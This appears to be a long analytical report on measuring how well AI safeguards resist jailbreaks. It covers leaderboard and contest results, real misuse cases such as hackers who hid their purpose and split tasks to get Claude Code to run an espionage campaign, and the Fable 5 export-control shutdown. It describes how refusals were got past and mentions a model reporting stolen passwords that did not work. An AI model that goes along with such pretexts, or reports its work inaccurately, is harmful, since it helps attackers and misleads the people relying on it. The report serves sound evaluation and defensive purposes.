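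The announcement also overstates what $58 can buy. It says this was enough for an attack that got harmful information "across every domain we tested", but in the full report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. The random jailbreaks tended to work in only one, and none worked in biology.

For Claude and GPT, where the search found nothing, the team gives a minimum cost of about $14,200. By a statistical rule of thumb, if 1,000 random tries all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such tries would succeed, so the team substitutes 3 for *W* to calculate the minimum. The figure is the same wherever the search failed, including for Grok in biology, so readers can't use it to judge whether Claude is safer than GPT.

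The $14,200 figure also applies only to someone who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. That amount would not deter a government or a well-funded group. Anthropic paid almost four times as much in its 2025 public contest.

### What the automatic grader missed

The team had several hundred thousand answers, too many to read by hand, so they used an AI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to grade them. The model scored how fully each answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks for the attack to count as a success.

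Team members then labelled 600 answers by hand and compared their labels with the grader's. The grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At that rate, false alarms would add about two successes in a set of 72, which could hardly turn a failed attack into a universal jailbreak. The missed successes matter more, because they mean the true counts for Grok and Gemini are probably higher than the published ones.

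The grader's misses also weaken the finding that no jailbreak was universal in biology, where it overlooked a third of the real successes. Suppose an attack got real help on all 72 biological requests and the grader missed a third of the answers at random. The attack would score about 48, short of the 54 it needed. Misses may be less common for attacks that work well, since attacks did reach 54 in explosives, where the grader missed 27%. The biology miss rate is also based on only 60 real successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 46%. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than the same finding in cyber would have been, because the grader missed only 11% of real successes in cyber.

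Grading errors probably don't explain the gap between the companies. In a random sample of 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the labellers found no real jailbreaks. But those models are older than the ones at the top of the leaderboard, and a sample with no real jailbreaks can't show how often the grader misses them.

Neither the grader nor the labellers checked whether the dangerous answers were correct. The labellers were experts in attacking AI models, not in weapons, and asked only whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to judge. Anthropic's researchers found that some jailbreaks made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions, though Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models improve. The 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok in FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold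 Gap* (2026), elicit detailed answers to forbidden questions, but some of those answers may be wrong.

### Attackers who adapt

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising a prompt based on the model's responses. Each live model would have needed a separate search, which would have cost too much across thousands of combinations. The team acknowledges that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

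Researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, sent about 30,000 single prompts to 15 closed models, then attacked the same models in conversations where the attacker could rephrase and build up context, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

Attack success on Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversation. On GPT-5.4 it rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest rates against single prompts, also in the low single digits, but rose to between 11% and 16% in conversation. Amazon's Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite did fairly badly against single prompts, well behind Claude, but had the lowest rate of all in conversation, at about 8%.

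A model's settings also affect how well it resists attacks. The conversational attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half as often with it on. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning setting, so customers who choose a faster, cheaper setting may have even less protection than the leaderboard suggests.

Cisco's researchers also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which summarises a July 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. Amy Chang, who leads the Cisco research, told the Journal that every model remains vulnerable to someone who keeps trying long enough. Digital Trends doesn't specify which versions the researchers attacked. Getting one potentially dangerous answer is also much easier than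 getting 54 out of 72.

### A minimum that developers can meet

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A developer meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the 67 techniques, alone or combined, lets attackers reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Developers can choose their own defences, but FAR.AI recommends several layers, such as filters on questions and answers and monitors on the model's reasoning and internal signals.

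The argument for the standard is that companies already sell models that resist these attacks, using defences they have described publicly, so a company that falls short can't claim the problem is unsolved. This is what SaferAI calls peer practice, but FAR.AI applies it to how products behave rather than to what companies promise in their policies. The standard also provides a usable numerical threshold for jailbreaks, which SaferAI found missing from all twelve frameworks.

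FAR.AI acknowledges that the standard is low. Under the leaderboard's cut-off, an attack that worked on 70% of the requests about explosives would not count as universal, though it would alarm most people. Because the list of techniques is fixed, developers could also train their models against it. That would still help, because real attackers use the same techniques, but passing the test might then be weaker evidence of how well a model resists new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change and to add adaptive attacks.

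The leading companies took some time to meet the standard. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards reflect more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They say recent tests by their team and others show that these companies' current safeguards are much more robust than earlier ones, though still imperfect. This supports the trend the UK institute saw in its two systems.

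### From one attempt to fifteen

Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, put its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* online in December 2026. The company has published reports on 78 model releases. For 54 models, it measures how often attackers get help with chemical or biological weapons. It takes its attacks from public contests in which people win prizes for breaking models whose names they don't know.

The main figure in the table is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, given for three closed models from November 2026. The figures for 15 attempts are calculated, not measured, and assume that attempts are independent.

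| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 15 independent attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 15 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 58.5% | 6.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 29.5% | 3.3% | 39.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% | 35.7% |

If each attempt on Gemini 4 Neon has a 5.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of fifteen independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.943¹⁵, or about 58.5%.

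Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, though, because some requests are harder to get answered than others. Suppose a model never answers half of the forbidden requests and answers the other half on 11.4% of attempts, so the average is still 5.7%. After 15 attempts per request, an attacker would have answers to about 42% of them, compared with 58.5% if every attempt had the same 5.7% chance. In the extreme case, where an attack either always works on a request or never does, repeating it wouldn't get any more requests answered.

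An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, may do better on the fifteenth attempt than on the first, as Cisco saw with most of the models it tested. The developer may also notice the failed attempts and close the account.

Gray Swan's contest in November shows how much attackers differ. About 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages got past a model's safeguards. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of succeeding, only about 6% of people who sent a hundred messages would have failed every time. Almost three quarters of the participants never succeeded. Many of them probably gave up early, but the 1,179 who succeeded did so more than 130 times each on average. An average rate therefore overstates a typical novice's ability and understates a practised attacker's.

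A rate measured over 15 attempts would avoid these problems because it doesn't require assuming that the attempts are independent. Gray Swan uses such a measure for prompt injection. Attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. These rates cover only prompt injection, so they don't measure how easily the models can be misused for weapons. On chemical and biological misuse, iAfrica reports only that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

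Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. In the November contest, attacks succeeded most often against Nemotron (11.4% of attempts) and least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%).

FAR.AI found a more extreme case when it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, in *Security Stress Test* (2026). Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. One of these attacks, a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model, worked on the new one unchanged. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft many of the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

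### Who pays the testers

The UK institute is publicly funded and has no product to sell. But it tests safeguards in partnership with the companies, and its trends report doesn't name the two systems it compares. Customers therefore can't tell from the report whether they use the system whose safeguards lasted ten minutes.

FAR.AI names the companies it ranks. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the board of METR and used to work at Google DeepMind, which came third of four, so there is no sign of favouritism towards his former employer. But FAR.AI has an interest in seeing its own standard adopted, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. It sent the full findings to all four companies before publication so that they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. Its press release quotes a Cambridge professor who praises the work, but includes no response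 from the companies.

Gray Swan has more commercial ties. It sells tools for attacking and protecting AI systems, so alarming results could bring it customers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*, and OpenAI's models did well on several of its tests. Gray Swan also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open model did very badly. The company says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for others to check OpenAI's good results.

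The testers are also not fully independent of one another. The UK institute's data on capability and robustness came from a contest it reported on jointly with Gray Swan.

### How every system can break while a test finds nothing

UK AISI reported universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and seven months later FAR.AI found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be right, partly because the two groups tested different models. UK AISI's report covers the period up to October 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI released new models and strengthened their safeguards after that.

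The attackers differed even more. The institute's experts could spend hours on one model, learn from its refusals and invent new attacks, while FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance and built from known parts. FAR.AI found no jailbreak for Claude or GPT by that method, but a great many could still exist. At the upper limit of FAR.AI's own 95% estimate, 3 random combinations in 1,000 could still work. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that would be about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The true number may well be zero, but 1,000 random draws aren't enough to establish that.

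The testers also count different things as a break.

| Tester | How it attacks | What it counts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Experts adapt to each system | A jailbreak that works across a range of requests | Found in every system tested |
| FAR.AI | 1,500 fixed attacks | Success on at least 75% of a domain's requests | None for two of four models |
| Gray Swan | Attacks collected in public contests | The share of attempts that succeed | 1.4% to 6.2% for the three closed models above |
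| Cisco | Conversations that adapt to refusals | The share of attacks that succeed | About 8% to 88% across 15 closed models |

FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol means that no attack reached 75%. Many single attempts could still have succeeded, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% in biology does not show a decline from Sol. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models.

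The best-supported finding is therefore the difference between companies within a single test. FAR.AI tested Grok and Claude under nearly the same conditions and found 448 universal jailbreaks for one and none for the other, a difference too large for any plausible grading error to explain.

FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will try another, so the public is only as safe as the weakest of the leading models. This holds if the weaker model is good enough for the attacker's purpose. FAR.AI did not test how useful the answers were, so its results don't show how much help an attacker would lose by switching from Claude Fable 5 to Grok 4.5.

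The UK institute claims only that strong safeguards on the most capable models can delay the spread of dangerous abilities, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. It expects these abilities to spread eventually because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper. In late 2025, the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, which suggests how long the delay might last. But it lasts that long only if every company with a leading model maintains strong safeguards. In July 2026, a few hundred dollars was enough to get past the safeguards on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro outside biology, so those safeguards did little to delay access to the models' other abilities.

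## What attackers have done with deployed models, and how much it helped them

Testers usually stop once a model has given them a forbidden answer, but real attackers then have to use it. Most of what the public knows about these attackers comes from the developers whose models they used.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude Code, its coding product, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The company's report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

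The hackers built a system that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude. The copies scanned the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

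Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers hid their purpose. They claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and gave Claude tasks that each looked harmless without the rest of the plan. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected. The hackers got into some of their targets before this monitoring ended the campaign.

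Outside experts have had little evidence for checking this account. Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that help other defenders look for the same attacker. It did publish indicators for several groups in 2026. Anthropic inferred the 80% to 90% figure from the pattern and speed of requests, which peaked at several operations a second, but it did not show the calculation.

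Even if the figure is right, it measures Claude's share of the work and doesn't show how much the hackers needed Claude. They relied mostly on standard open-source tools that a skilled team could have run itself. Claude also claimed to have found passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. The request rates make it believable that the campaign was largely automated, but they don't show that it would have failed without AI.

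### Criminals, spies and scientists in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical.

One group spied on Ukrainian and European governments, embassies and drone makers. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces them to spend time and money building new ones. Automatic rewriting makes that defence much less effective.

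Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless paid, used Claude to work quickly through unfamiliar networks. In one case they went from a single stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

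A lone French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a hosted model. The keys' owners paid for the computing, and the attacks were mixed in with their normal traffic.

Google has also reported that a criminal used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. Larsen's *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* reports that Google's analysts caught a criminal using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about). The analysts believe AI helped develop the exploit.

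In a case that didn't involve hacking, a Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as users' matches on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 fake personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 real people. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which the model couldn't do.

Anthropic describes five cases of scientists doing biology research that could lead to either medicines or weapons. It does not claim that any of them meant harm.

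### Which of these cases were jailbreaks

Few of these cases are clearly jailbreaks in the strict sense, in which someone uses a prompt to get help that a safeguard was meant to block.

| Case | Why the model helped | Jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | The hackers lied to a model trained to refuse such work | Yes |
| Russian espionage, ShinyHunters affiliates, lone activist | Anthropic does not explain | Unknown |
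| Bird flu research | The older models had no safeguard against this kind of research | No |
| Research on new toxins | Anthropic had designed its classifier to let such work through | No |
| Grant application on poxviruses | The request looked legitimate | No |
| Dating apps | The instructions looked like ordinary role-play | No |

The 2025 espionage campaign also relied partly on requests that looked legitimate because each task was one that security staff do every day. It counts as a jailbreak because the hackers used a false story to overcome a refusal.

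The bird flu researcher was planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models provided mainly clerical help. The toxin researchers could use stronger models because they were designing new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons, while Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons.

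Claude Opus 5 wrote the whole proposal for the poxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The project involved weakening a virus, which is useful for making vaccines. It would also show which genes help the virus evade the immune system, and someone could use that knowledge to make a virus more dangerous. A classifier can't tell from the text which use the scientist intends.

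Anthropic can't see what people do on their own computers, so its report includes no case that depended on a privately run open-weight model, which people could misuse without a jailbreak.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Better resistance to jailbreaks would help against hackers who use a false story. It would not help against the toxin research unless Anthropic also extended its safeguards to that subject, which would somewhat hinder people developing drugs. For requests that look legitimate, Anthropic concludes that developers need to know who is asking, and it recommends offering advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users.

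That conclusion is reasonable, but the same cases show how easily people evade account checks. All five biology cases involved users in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Some went through resellers, and one platform hid its users' requests by using an arrangement under which conversations were not stored. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that, according to Google, black-market prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. Prices could have risen because more criminals want the accounts or because developers have made them harder to steal.

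That platform served dozens of life scientists. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request from the platform for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform was also set up to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. FAR.AI had warned that attackers would switch models in this way.

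Anthropic has not explained how the three hacking operations avoided refusals, which is a serious gap. Stronger safeguards might have stopped the attackers if they used jailbreaks. But if Claude helped because each request looked like normal programming or security work, those safeguards would have made little difference unless they also blocked honest programmers.

Anthropic says it found no hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger cyber safeguards. This is encouraging, but Fable was on sale for only part of the period, and the public can't use Mythos.

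### What the case reports leave out

Developers write most of these reports and decide which cases to include. They have reasons to publish cases they handled well, and reporting that a model carried out a sophisticated attack also advertises what the model can do. They may also withhold details to protect victims or avoid teaching other attackers. Outsiders can't tell why a developer left something out.

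The reports also cover only misuse that somebody detected. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that skilled attackers may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using open-source models or other providers, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. A safeguard's successes are also easy to miss, because someone who gives up after a refusal leaves little to investigate.

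A count of known cases alone doesn't give a rate of misuse. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. There would have been about 920 such accounts in total if it had caught nine in ten, and about 8,300 if it had caught one in ten. Nobody outside the company knows what share it caught, or how many accounts did legitimate security work over the same period.

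Reports from several companies can still show a general trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers at the end of 2025 were making "productivity gains" in research, deception and malware writing. By November 2026, the group was describing a move from basic prompting to teams of agents working on their own. Anthropic saw the same change among its own users, so it is unlikely to be limited to one company's products.

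None of these reports can show what the attackers would have achieved without AI, because there is no comparison group. Experiments can provide one, though only for tasks that are safe to give to volunteers.

### Novices in a laboratory

The most careful experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, who worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 had leading AI models and the internet, and 76 had the internet without AI. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the AI group had roughly the access of an attacker who could get past every classifier.

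The trial's main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with AI having cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by about 2.6, or had any effect in between.

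The uncertainty is large because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others) and did so about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than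 the result they had registered in advance.

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle equipment. The models also often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and advised on parts of the design, but had no authority over the design. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

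The trial's biggest limitation is the age of its models, which included Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology. It no longer makes that claim about its current models. The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

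The trial doesn't directly measure how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, either, because it compared unrestricted AI with no AI. An attacker facing working safeguards could still ask a hosted model how to grow cells, which thousands of students need to know, and could take the questions it refused to an open-weight model. A jailbreak adds only the help that neither of these would give. For a novice in mid-2025, that was probably less than the total benefit of AI, which was itself modest. A newer model might increase both.

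### Answers and plans

AI helped novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people difficult biology problems relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

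This study also used models from around mid-2025, so newer models don't explain why the effect was so much larger than in the laboratory. Many of the problems required choosing correct statements from a list or writing a short answer, which a model can do without any lab work. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people who learned to use them well might gain more.

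Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting weapons-relevant information despite the safeguards. A jailbreak would have helped very little on these tasks, because hardly anyone needed one. Anthropic and OpenAI have since strengthened their biology safeguards, so a jailbreak probably helps more now.

Making a workable plan takes more than factual knowledge. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some had a pre-release Amazon model, and others had only internet search. Specialists then graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing who had used the model.

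The specialists sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over internet search only for radiological attacks. Amazon's result suggests that a model can give expert-quality instructions without improving a novice's plan much more than a search engine would. This matters for outside groups' jailbreak tests, which mostly count how often a model gives detailed forbidden answers.

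The study measured improvement in two ways. It compared people who wrote a plan from scratch using the model with people who did so without it. It also had one group write plans without the model, then revise them with it on a second day. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so any improvement on the second day may partly reflect the extra time. The first comparison doesn't have this problem. Amazon was also testing its own product, though specialists from an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, co-wrote the study.

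### Why hacking is different

An AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, because most of the work is running commands on a computer. The practical difficulties that held novices back in the laboratory don't arise in this work. That may be why the case reports describe completed break-ins in cybersecurity, but only research and grant applications in biology.

There is less controlled evidence on hackers. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed novices who used AI agents in hacking contests and concluded that the agents made it easier to get started by giving the novices a structure to follow. The study was not a randomized trial, and contest challenges are designed to be solvable, so it can't show how much AI would help a novice attack a real company.

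Anthropic claims that the lone activist, the criminals and the Russian spies each did work that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The speed and number of the break-ins support this, but it remains the company's judgement. Some of the attackers were not beginners. A Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products included two computing students, one of whom had already interned at a security company.

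Attackers mostly used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, fake emails and unpatched software. According to The National CIO Review, the current advantage of using AI comes from efficiency. Greater efficiency can still do a great deal of harm. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign, the same team could in principle have attacked five to ten times as many targets as it could by hand. The gain would be smaller if checking Claude's false claims took much of their time, and larger if AI also let them go after victims who had not been worth the effort before.

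## The Claude Fable 5 shutdown and how jailbreaks are rated

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for 19 days. Officials had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since proposed scales for rating jailbreaks, and the Fable 5 case is a useful test of both.

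### From release to relaunch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use, and Anthropic gave it the strongest safeguards it had ever put on a model. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

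Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted senior administration officials on Thursday 11 June, according to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which relays reporting by Fortune and Politico. Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, so Jassy may have been responding to that request.

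On Friday evening, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. Export controls normally stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad, but US rules can also treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic could therefore no longer offer the models to foreign nationals, including its foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

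On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to add new guardrails and classifiers.

The controls went beyond the problem Amazon had reported because they also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and whose users were vetted defenders with no need to jailbreak it. Users in the United States lost access for two weeks, and partners elsewhere were still waiting for access when the controls ended. The controls were also poorly suited to preventing misuse of Fable 5. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the technique while a security researcher in London lost access.

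### Amazon's interests

Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude models through its cloud service, AWS, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. That makes a deliberately exaggerated warning less likely. But Amazon also builds competing models and does a lot of business with the US government, so it had conflicting interests. According to The Executive Brief, an Amazon spokesperson told Fortune that governments often seek advice.

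These interests don't affect whether the technique worked, and Anthropic accepts that it did. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence and joined Anthropic in drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The administration said little in public about its reasons. CyberScoop reported that Amazon's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities had alarmed the administration. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* says officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" so Fable could return to general release.

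Officials could have made a better case for the shutdown. Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. Two days after launch, a large and technically competent company reported that the safeguards had failed. Nobody could know overnight how serious the failure was, and a foreign intelligence service would not need weeks to exploit it. A short shutdown can be reasonable under those conditions even if the alarm turns out to be false.

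Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It tried Amazon's examples on older and competing models, and several, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic also said that the technique had reached only the edge of what Fable 5 blocks. Fable 5 blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin, and Anthropic had made this margin much wider than for any earlier model. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it gets an answer from inside the margin, "narrow harmful" if it unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. It rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor.

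Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely took Anthropic's side. She said the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report", according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). She also said the researchers had found the vulnerabilities by asking the model questions. Moussouris doesn't work for Amazon or Anthropic, but Anthropic gave her the report.

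In *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Techzine also considers the jailbreak minor at most, but says it knew very little about the specifics.

By the usual definition, though, this was a jailbreak, because Fable 5 gave help that its safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic moved towards accepting this. In June, a source at the company told Axios that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By the end of the month, Anthropic was calling it a bypass and had trained a new classifier to stop it.

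The exploit code is harder to dismiss than the vulnerabilities. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. Finding flaws that other models can already find counts as low risk, and the classifiers block much of it only as part of the safety margin. Exploit development counts as high risk, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Amazon's single exploit demonstration therefore seems to be the kind of output Anthropic fully intended to block. A much weaker model could write the same code, which is a good reason to think the exploit did no harm, but the safeguard still failed to block it.

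Anthropic's comparison is also incomplete. If weaker models can find the flaws in Amazon's report, those flaws were easy to find, and the comparison doesn't show what the same technique would have got out of Fable 5 on code with harder flaws. A classifier that reads a request to examine code usually can't tell in advance whether the code contains an easy flaw or one that only Mythos could spot, so wording that gets past the classifier in one case might also work in the other.

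Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Trying it on programs with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find could settle this, but Anthropic's announcement describes no such test. Anthropic also doesn't say there how many attempts the weaker models needed or whether anyone pointed them to the right part of the code, which makes a known flaw much easier to find.

### The new classifier

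Anthropic responded by training a classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If so, and if Opus 4.8's own safeguards don't block the request, a user blocked by the new classifier may get much the same answer from the older model, and the classifier would then have prevented almost no harm. The classifier is valuable only if the technique could have got more out of Fable 5 than Amazon's report showed, which Anthropic denies.

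Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported prompt and doesn't change the model's abilities. Fable 5 can still find the flaws if a request gets past the classifier. The 99% figure covers a technique Anthropic already knew about, and an attacker who had read about the fix would try a different one.

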